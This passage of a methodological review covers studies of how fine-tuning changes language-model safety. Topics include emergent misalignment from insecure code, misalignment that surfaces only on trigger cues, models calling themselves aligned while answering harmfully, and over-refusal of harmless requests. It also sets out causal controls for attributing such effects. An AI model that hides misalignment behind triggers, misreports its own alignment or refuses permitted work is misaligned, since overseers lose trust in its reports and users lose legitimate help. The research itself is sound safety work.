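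This is better evidence, but the researchers measured belief after training rather than setting it directly. The two sets of answers also differed enough in wording for a simple word-counting program to tell them apart, so some feature of the wording could have affected both belief and misalignment.

The belief account may be compatible with the persona account. Someone who confidently states what they know to be false is lying, so a model's disbelief in the training answers could be what makes them resemble a dishonest speaker's. This would be consistent with the finding that models trained on false answers moved most along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The insecure-code results also fit, since GPT-4o can presumably recognise a security flaw, and there is no reason to insert one unless the user asks.

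The two sets of false answers scored about the same on all eight persona vectors, including the one for evil, although one set caused more misalignment. The check proposed by Chen and colleagues would have flagged both sets as false without showing which was more dangerous. Filters for harmful content flagged almost nothing in either set.

Refusal and misalignment again changed differently. Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing after training on even the mildest errors, while its misalignment kept rising with their severity. In that model, a refusal test would have detected damage but shown little about how much the rest of its behaviour had changed.

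### One bad character or several faults

Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters in general. If the model had only exchanged one character for another, it should be as consistent as before. They gave GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models descriptions of 100 people and had each model answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each person, on a scale from 0 to 5.

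Training on insecure code moved the models' answers towards the ends of the scale. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its answers, which rose to 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after insecure code. On a personality questionnaire, only insecure code increased the share of the most extreme ratings, which was 30 percent originally, 27 percent after secure code and 60 percent after insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question again as the same person. Across the four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 percent after insecure code and 60 percent after secure code.

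Most of the loss of consistency therefore comes with any fine-tuning of this kind, and only the rest is evidence that harmful data has a special effect. A general loss of ability isn't a good explanation, because the insecure-code models did well on a knowledge test and GPT-4o could still follow the instructions for giving a rating. The differences between the 100 people's average answers grew instead of shrinking, so a single villain hadn't simply replaced them all. But a model that had become inclined to extreme opinions could still give more extreme answers in every role, even if the way it represents the roles was undamaged.

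Costa and Vicente looked for such damage in one of the Qwen models. Across 1,000 persona descriptions, the model's activations varied along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The difference was mostly in the final layers. This supports their view, though it comes from only one training run on each kind of code.

Weckauff and colleagues found another inconsistency, between how models behave and how they describe themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and had it choose whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI was more like itself. The table compares its choices with the share of 350 questions that it answered harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

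| Training data | Chose the misaligned description (%) | Questions with a harmful answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100 | 87–93 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 65 |
| Security advice | 0 | 97 |
| Legal advice | 0 | 92 |

The first three models also tended to recognise their harmful answers as their own. The insecure-code model recognised only 14 percent of its harmful answers, but 97 percent of its harmless ones. When asked directly to assess themselves, the last three models gave somewhat more misaligned ratings than the original model gave itself.

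Weckauff and colleagues attribute the split to the subject of the training data, but it also matches where the data came from. The financial, medical and sports sets all came from one research group, and the other three came from elsewhere. According to Vetter and colleagues, the creators of the legal and security sets had filtered out overtly harmful answers. A model trained on subtler harm might change its advice without changing its description of itself. Training on medical advice from both sources would show whether the subject or the subtlety of the harm matters.

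Either way, the persona account needs a qualification. A false self-description doesn't rule out a coherent bad character, since a liar might well claim to be honest. But Weckauff and colleagues' early analysis suggests that the models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment along nearly perpendicular directions. If so, training can change one without changing the other. Asking a model whether it is safe would miss some of the most harmful models in the table.

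### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Emergent misalignment can look easy to repair. OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, the rate of misaligned answers was zero.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives reason to doubt such results. It examines three common remedies: diluting the harmful data with harmless data, training afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds to the training data an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour implies less about the speaker, as it did when a teacher requested insecure code.

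After any of the three remedies, a model could appear aligned on standard questions but still show the same broad misalignment as a model that had received no remedy when the prompt contained certain cues. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that cues resembling the training context can have this effect, but the inoculation experiments showed that cues can be hard to predict. OpenAI's repaired model scored zero on a fixed set of open-ended questions, which doesn't show whether it would still misbehave in a setting closer to its original training.

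Berczi and colleagues produced a simple version of this with prompts alone. Their prompts mixed tagged facts about Hitler with untagged answers from an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.3 70B almost always identified itself as Hitler when the question had the tags, and stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to take on the Hitler persona only in the presence of tags, then tried to undo this by adding assistant answers to the prompt. Tagged answers lowered the rate at which the model identified as Hitler from 60 percent to zero. Untagged answers raised it to 72 percent, so evidence of good behaviour in one context did not repair behaviour in the other.

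## What it takes to attribute a change to one cause

Showing that an edit changed a model's behaviour is much easier than showing which part of the edit caused the change. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations, has terms for this distinction.

### Total effects, mediators and fat-handed interventions

The total effect of an edit is the whole difference it makes to an outcome, by whatever route:

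total effect = (mean outcome with the edit) − (mean outcome without it)

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to call itself Maria, and its refusal rate falls from 90 to 60 percent. If the fine-tuning is the only difference between the original model and the new one, its total effect is −30 percentage points. A developer deciding whether the fine-tuned model is safe enough to release may need only this number.

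Someone who says that refusals fell because the model stopped calling itself an AI is making a claim about a mediator, as Zhong and Li did about persona. Write Y(e, m) for the refusal rate without the edit (e = 0) or with it (e = 1), when the mediator has the value m. Let m₀ be the mediator's value in the original model and m₁ its value after the edit. The total effect is then the sum of two parts:

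indirect effect = Y(0, m₁) − Y(0, m₀)

direct effect = Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₁)

To measure the indirect effect, one would give the original model the new self-description and change nothing else. If its refusal rate fell from 90 to 80 percent, self-description would account for 10 of the 30 points, and the other 20 would have come by other routes. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

It is hard to change one thing about a model's persona and nothing else. Most persona edits change several variables at once, which philosophers of science call a fat-handed intervention. The reinforcement learning that produced the real Maria changed the model's self-description, but the model also began to answer in first-person testimony and to take sides more readily. A strong edit can also make a model less coherent, as steering did in Zhong and Li's experiment. If self-description, register and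 coherence all change together and refusals fall, we can measure the total effect but can't tell which changes caused it.

A change in register may be a rival explanation or part of the effect, depending on what caused it. If calling itself Maria makes a model talk like Maria, and talking that way affects refusal, adjusting for register would remove part of the effect of the self-description. If the training changed the register separately, for example by rewarding engaging answers, the adjustment is necessary. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models' errors rose by 7.4 points, or by 7.0 after adjusting for answer length. The 0.4-point difference is part of the effect of warmth if warmth itself led to shorter answers, but not if the training examples merely happened to be shorter.

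Leaving out incoherent answers, as many studies of emergent misalignment do, causes a similar problem. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are misaligned, 55 harmless and 25 incoherent. The rate of misalignment among coherent answers is 20 in 75, or 27 percent. If a second model gives 25 more incoherent answers and 25 fewer harmless ones, the rate rises to 20 in 50, or 40 percent, even though the number of misaligned answers is the same.

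### Four ways to teach the same safety rules

In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a model keeps to safety rules better when they are part of its identity. Zhang wrote twelve rules in three ways. The plain version stated them as commands, such as not to assist illegal activities. The creed version told the model that it believed in the faith of the Borrowed Spark and followed the commandments of an invented Saint Lumina, most of them in the form "you shall not". The third version, which Zhang calls non-identity, had no religion and expressed the rules as professional commitments, nearly all beginning "I will".

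A teacher model answered the same prompts under each version, and its answers became the training data. Each training set had 130 examples: 70 harmful requests, 30 attempts to trick the model and 30 harmless questions. A fourth set kept the creed but replaced 20 of the harmless questions with exchanges in which the assistant described its nature and reflected on its refusals. In these exchanges, the assistant called itself a Borrowed Spark when asked what it truly was.

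Zhang used LoRA to fine-tune three models on each set and gave them 320 requests from HarmBench. Two judge models labelled the replies. Zhang settled disputed and borderline cases by hand, without seeing which model had written the reply. The table gives refusal rates in percent and the average gain in percentage points.

| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
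| None (original model) | 57.8 | 59.4 | 50.9 | – |
| Plain rules | 64.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 | 3.3 |
| Creed | 67.8 | 62.8 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| Creed and self-descriptions | 63.7 | 63.4 | 54.1 | 4.4 |
| Commitments without a creed | 74.4 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 19.1 |

The commitments without a creed did significantly better than the creed in all three models. Repeated training runs on Llama differed by only about 1 point, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain Llama's gap. The creed's advantage over plain rules was smaller and was not significant in Qwen.

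A single case of a large gain without identity language is enough to refute the claim that such language is necessary for one. Zhang has three such cases, at least if identity means the religious identity in the creed. Showing that a model needs no sense of who it is would take a stricter test, because the non-identity version still contains self-description. Its prompt describes the assistant as committed to ethical behaviour and mentions "my role" and "my purpose". In one printed training answer, the assistant refuses to play a character without restrictions and says that its principles "aren't a persona I can shed", which is close to the idea Zhang set out to challenge.

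The experiment can't show what made the commitments more effective, because they differ from the creed in many ways. Zhang notes that the answers are shorter and more direct. They also give different reasons. When a user with heart problems asks how many energy drinks to have, the answer without a creed says that the combination is dangerous and recommends a doctor. The creed answer cites commandments, and wrongly attributes a duty to serve humanity sincerely to the ones on unlawful acts and vulnerable people. A model may learn less from a refusal whose stated reason doesn't match the rule.

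The set with self-descriptions is also fat-handed, because adding them meant removing two thirds of the harmless questions. Having fewer harmless questions should increase refusals, yet refusals in Llama and Gemma were 3 to 4 points lower than with the creed alone. The self-descriptions may therefore have weakened refusal in those models, but a fair comparison would add them while keeping all 30 harmless questions.

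### Whether the models became safer or only more reluctant

Zhang did not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and HarmBench contains only harmful ones. The paper rules out over-refusal because scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, barely differed between the four kinds of training. But exam questions contain little that would trigger a refusal, and in Merzouk and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B kept its test scores while refusing more harmless prompts.

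Zhang also says that the gains across categories of request are consistent with a broadly higher tendency to refuse. If that is the explanation, one should look for over-refusal. Some of the refusals counted for Gemma were not really refusals, because the model sometimes responded to requests for copyrighted text by asking the user to supply the passage. This doesn't change the ranking, because even without any of Gemma's copyright refusals the rate would be about 71 percent, above the 57.5 percent for the creed.

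The gains also came from different kinds of request in different models, which an average over the three models hides. The published rates imply that Qwen refused 47 more requests after training on the commitments, and 34 of these were for copyrighted material. Llama refused 53 more, of which only 5 were for copyrighted material. Qwen may have become much more likely to refuse requests for copyrighted material but only slightly more likely to refuse those involving violence or fraud.

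### Separating the refusal from its reason

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed a smaller part of the training data and did measure over-refusal. A typical safety answer opens with a refusal sentence ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and then gives a rationale, the reason for refusing. Kim and Kim took 256 harmful requests and prepared versions of each answer with only the refusal sentence, only the rationale, or both. They mixed each set of answers with 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Starting from pretrained models reduced the influence of any earlier refusal training.

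The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests. The XSTest and OKTest questions are harmless but sound dangerous.

| Safety answers in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Refusal sentence only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
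| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| Varied refusal sentences and rationale | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |

Removing the refusal sentence from the training data and keeping only the rationale made the model answer far more harmless questions. The version trained on both wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, while the rationale-only version gave instructions but still warned that blowing up a house was illegal and dangerous. The rationale-only version also answered slightly more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, but the two were about equal on four other benchmarks, which include attempts to trick the model.

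That warning about the house contains no stock refusal phrase, so word-matching would count it as compliance. Kim and Kim avoided this error by having a judge model read the whole reply.

Kim and Kim also checked whether length could explain the result. Rationales are about four times as long as refusal sentences, so they cut each rationale to one sentence of roughly the same length as a refusal sentence. Models trained on the shortened rationales still answered many more harmless questions than models trained on refusal sentences.

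The neutral opening is the most informative control. "Thank you for asking!" doesn't refuse anything, but adding it to every rationale lowered the share of XSTest questions answered from 71 to 44 percent. The refusal sentence lowered it to 39 percent, so the neutral opening reproduced 27 of the 32 points. On OKTest it reproduced 14 of 19 points. Varying the refusal sentence removed about half of its effect on XSTest and about three quarters on OKTest. Most of the harm seems to come from opening every safety answer the same way, and less from what the words mean.

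The model may learn to produce a fixed opening whenever a question contains words such as "blow up". Kim and Kim tested this by removing individual words from harmless XSTest questions and measuring how the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. Among the 79 questions whose results they inspected by hand, the risky word had the largest influence in 48 after training on both parts, and in none after training on the rationale alone. After training on the rationale alone, the model relied on words that mattered to the meaning in 78 of the questions.

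The paper's last test is weaker than it looks. It added the refusal sentence only to answers about one keyword at a time, such as "drug" or "money". The paper reports that the models then refused more harmless questions containing that keyword, while their other answers stayed about the same. The share of harmless "money" questions that the models answered fell from 60 to 36 percent when the sentence was added to answers about money, but it also fell to 42 percent when the sentence was added to answers about any of the other four keywords. Only 6 of the 24 points were therefore specific to the keyword, or 3 of the 50 test questions.

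Zhang's conditions also differ in how their answers open. In the printed answers about hacking a bank, the plain and creed versions both begin "I cannot and will not provide", while the version without a creed begins by rejecting the user's framing. If the creed answers used fixed openings more often, this could have affected the models' refusals independently of the creed. A simple count of the openings in each training set would show whether they were more common in the creed answers.

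### Unfamiliar text

An edited training answer is usually less like the model's own writing than the original answer was. To test whether this affects safety, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used two public sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples each. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the answers supplied with the data and another on answers that Llama-3.2-1B had written to the same instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench.

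Fine-tuning the model on the supplied answers made it comply with many more unsafe requests, while fine-tuning it on its own answers had much less effect. With the Dolly questions, its own answers made it slightly safer after one pass through the data and only slightly less safe than the original after more passes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from the content or format of new text rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

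This control rules out further training alone as the cause of the damage, but it can't identify which property of new text is responsible. A model's own answers are already probable, so training on them changes the weights less. They also keep the assistant's usual manner, length and formatting, so training on them doesn't push the model away from its default persona. Fraser and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with an explanation based on persona.

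Hunter's swearing experiment used a similar control. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the plain descriptions itself, and another model made them profane. The two trained copies of Llama therefore differed in how familiar their training text was as well as in how much it swore. A third copy could help separate these effects if it were trained on text that was as improbable to the original model as the profane descriptions but contained no swearing, for example the same descriptions in archaic English. If that copy showed no malice, unfamiliarity alone would not explain Hunter's result.

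Unfamiliar wording could also have hidden some of the creed's benefit in Zhang's study. Text about Saint Lumina is unlike anything a chat model normally writes. If strange text weakens refusal in general, the creed's modest gain may reflect a larger gain from the identity, partly offset by a loss from the wording. If each model wrote its own refusals under each set of rules, the texts would differ less in familiarity, although the creed's would probably still be stranger.

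### Lost ability that looks like safety

A damaged model may stop giving harmful answers because it has stopped giving useful answers to anything. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, when they trained six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers. They had the same examples translated into eight languages, so the language changed while the content stayed nearly constant.

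Before training, Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2 percent of unsafe requests in English. After training in English it complied with 69.8 percent, and after training in Hindi with 36.5 percent. The Hindi-trained model also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was collapsing, so the drop in unsafe compliance is not enough to conclude that training in Hindi made it much safer. When they trained models for five passes instead of one, compliance with unsafe requests often fell to zero, which they also attribute to collapse.

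In Gemma 3 1B, by contrast, training in English raised compliance with unsafe requests from 30.2 to 65.5 percent but hardly changed compliance with harmless ones. A general change in willingness or ability to answer is therefore a poor explanation for that model's loss of safety.

The harmless requests were more informative than the standard ability tests. Qwen3-0.6B's score on a short version of MMLU generally held steady or rose, and its perplexity on English text, which measures how badly a model predicts that text, showed no damage. The model may therefore have become more reluctant to answer rather than less able. Counting refusals and garbled replies separately would distinguish the two explanations and also catch replies in the wrong language, which Hawkins and colleagues occasionally saw.

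Incoherence can also make a model look more dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on school science questions with one-letter answers. Qwen3-4B then often answered safety questions with a single letter too, and the harm classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe.

This error affects conclusions about defences. After training on the science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 48.7 percent of the safety questions, according to Llama Guard. With SafeLoRA, a method that limits how far fine-tuning can move a model from its safety training, the most accurate version gave harmful answers to 5.8 percent. SafeLoRA also made the replies more coherent, so some of the 43-point improvement may have come from Llama Guard judging more readable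 text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity needs careful interpretation when the edit changes style, because a poem or a string of swear words can have high perplexity and still make sense.

### Scores that mix tone with harm

Hunter's judge model gave low marks to harmless answers that contained swearing, and a single misalignment score doesn't show whether it reflects an answer's tone or its harmfulness.

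Gulati and Raval (2026) used a score of this kind in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. A judge then rated the model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The average was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on questions without them.

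Each of those ratings is the worst of three answers. If a single answer is harmful with probability p, the chance that at least one of three is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)³

If each answer independently has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of three is harmful is 49 percent. The worst of three is a sensible measure of what a model might do, but it also rises when answers become more varied. An edit that loosened a model's style could therefore raise the score without raising the average harm. Gulati and Raval report that averaging the three answers gave the same trends, so this is less of a concern in their study.

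They suggest that text-only tests may underestimate the damage, but their comparison of images with text is harder to interpret because the two tests used different questions as well as different kinds of input. Asking the same questions with a picture and with a written description of it would test their suggestion directly.

The direction of a measured change can also depend on the judge and the choice of questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca. Between the first and fifth passes, the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful fell, while the share that another judge classified as compliant rose. Both results can be correct, since a model can engage with an unsafe request and still give a harmless answer. After training on arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests selected for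 clearly harmful intent.

Before using a judge, a researcher can measure its bias toward tone by rewriting a hundred harmless answers in the new tone, without changing what they say, and having the judge score both versions. Any difference in the scores is the judge's response to tone, and an effect of that size in the main experiment would be little evidence that the model's safety behaviour had changed.

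### Amount, strength and objective of training

Two training sets can differ in effect because one involves more training. The number of updates to the weights is

steps = examples × passes / batch size

Fraser and colleagues trained on 14,624 examples for five passes in batches of 64, or about 1,143 steps. With the same settings, a set half as large would give about 571 steps, so any difference between the two models could come from the content or from the number of steps. Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal training either. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the Dolly set cost $37.95 and the same number of Alpaca examples cost $17.42, because Dolly's contain more tokens. Zhang trained every model on 130 examples for 100 steps, so differences in those two numbers can't explain the results.

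The strength of each update also matters. In practice, LoRA changes the weights W to W + (α/r)BA, where r is the number of columns in B and α is a setting that scales the change. Hawkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B with α/r at 2 and at 8. The table shows how often the model complied with unsafe requests in English at each setting. Before training, it complied with 30.2 percent of them.

| Training language | α/r = 2 (%) | α/r = 8 (%) |
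|---|---|---|
| English | 44.1 | 65.5 |
| Portuguese | 36.8 | 72.0 |
| Hindi | 44.8 | 76.8 |

Portuguese did less damage than English at the lower setting but more at the higher one, so the result of a study that used only one setting would depend on which one it used. The same could be true of comparisons between a warm and a cold style, or between a creed and plain rules.

Gulati and Raval varied r itself while keeping α/r constant, and found that misalignment on questions with images rose from 39.1 at r = 8 to 71.4 at r = 256. They also report a score of 39.1 for data with only 10 percent harmful examples. The two scores and their error margins match to the second decimal place, which is unlikely for two different experiments, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

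The training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase or reduce, is a further possible cause. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises

−log π(y given x)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the training answer y after the prompt x. This makes every part of the answer more likely, including its style, its claims and its opening words. Reinforcement learning instead makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the scoring rule shapes the result. Merzouk and colleagues' latent adversarial training made models give fewer harmful answers whether they learned a good character or a bad one, which suggests that the objective did much of the work.

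One could separate the effect of the training objective from that of the answers' content by applying ordinary fine-tuning to the original model, using answers that a model wrote after reinforcement learning. If imitating Maria's answers made the original model as opinionated as the rewarded one, the answers would be enough to explain the change.

Outsiders may not know everything that a commercial model's training involves. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning on the same harmless data that made the open models less safe. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. If so, an experiment on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 could measure the combined effect of the researchers' fine-tuning and OpenAI's safety measures.

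### Crossing first-person voice with persona content

When an edit changes two things, the standard solution is to train four models instead of two, one for each combination. Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether first-person voice or a reckless persona weakens refusal. All the training answers give the same advice about houseplants:

- Impersonal and neutral: "The fern needs water once a week."
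- First-person and neutral: "I'd water the fern once a week."
- Impersonal and reckless: "Instructions are for timid people. The fern needs water once a week."
- First-person and reckless: "I never follow instructions, but I'd water the fern once a week."

The table gives invented refusal rates on harmful requests, in percent.

| Voice | Neutral content | Reckless persona |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 90 | 80 |
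| First-person | 86 | 50 |

The main effect of each factor is its average effect over both versions of the other:

effect of voice = [(86 − 90) + (50 − 80)] / 2 = −17 points

effect of persona = [(80 − 90) + (50 − 86)] / 2 = −23 points

The interaction is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

interaction = (50 − 80) − (86 − 90) = −26 points

A study that made both changes in one edit would compare only the first and last models and find that refusals fell by 40 points. Readers would attribute the whole fall to whichever change the title named, although the persona alone lowers refusals by 10 points and first-person language alone lowers them by 4. The remaining 26 points appear only when the two occur together. The main effects also add up to −40, but each is an average over cases with and without the other change, so neither gives the effect of making one change alone.

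Undoing one part of an edit can mislead in the opposite way, by making each part look like the main cause. Starting from the last model, changing only the voice back to impersonal would restore 30 of the 40 lost points, or 75 percent. Changing only the content back to neutral would restore 36, or 90 percent. Together, the two would account for 165 percent of the loss. So even if projecting out a persona direction restores most of a model's refusals, a second variable may have been just as necessary for losing them.

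The interaction also has to be larger than chance would produce. With 300 separate test requests per model, the interaction's standard error is about 4.5 points, which gives a margin of roughly 9 points. An interaction of −26 points is well outside that margin, while one of −5 could be due to chance. The margin reflects only the choice of requests and leaves out the randomness of training. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, copies of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their random seed complied with between 73 and 82 percent of unsafe requests.

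Three of Zhang's conditions fill all but one cell of such a table. The average refusal rates were 59.4 percent for commands without a creed, 62.7 percent for a creed addressed to "you", and 75.1 percent for first-person commitments without a creed. The missing condition is a creed in the first person. If its refusal rate matched that of the commitments, writing the rules in the first person would seem to matter more than the religion. If its rate were much lower, the creed itself would seem to reduce refusals. Either result would concern the use of first or second person in the teacher's instructions, not in the training answers, because the printed answers use "I" in every condition.

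### Comparisons for a sound claim

Suppose again that a model refuses less after learning to call itself Maria, and a researcher thinks the new self-description caused the change. The table pairs each rival explanation with a comparison that could rule it out.

| Rival explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Any further training weakens refusal | Equal training on the model's own answers |
| The training text was unfamiliar | Equally improbable answers that keep the old self-description |
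| The register changed as well | Both self-descriptions crossed with both registers |
| The model became less able or less careful in general | Harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, with garbled replies counted separately |
| The judge reacted to the tone | Pairs of answers that differ only in tone |
| The strength of training decided the result | At least two settings, with the same objective |
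| The result was luck | Several training runs with different seeds |

These comparisons test whether teaching the new self-description lowers refusal. To show that the training lowers refusal by changing the model's self-description, the researcher would also need to change the self-description in some other way. If it is responsible, prompting the original model to call itself Maria should lower its refusals, and getting the trained model to call itself an AI again, without mentioning safety or refusal, should restore them. Neither test is perfect, since a prompt can also change things other than the self-description, but a prompt and a training set are unlikely to have all the same side effects.

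A full set of controls is affordable for small open models. The four combinations of self-description and register, plus a model trained on its own answers and another trained on equally improbable text, make six conditions. With five seeds each, that is 30 training runs. Hawkins and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models for one paper. Commercial models cost more to train, and outsiders can't inspect their activations or control every step of the training. Researchers who can afford only one edited model and one original can still report the total effect of the edit, as long as they describe everything the edit changed.
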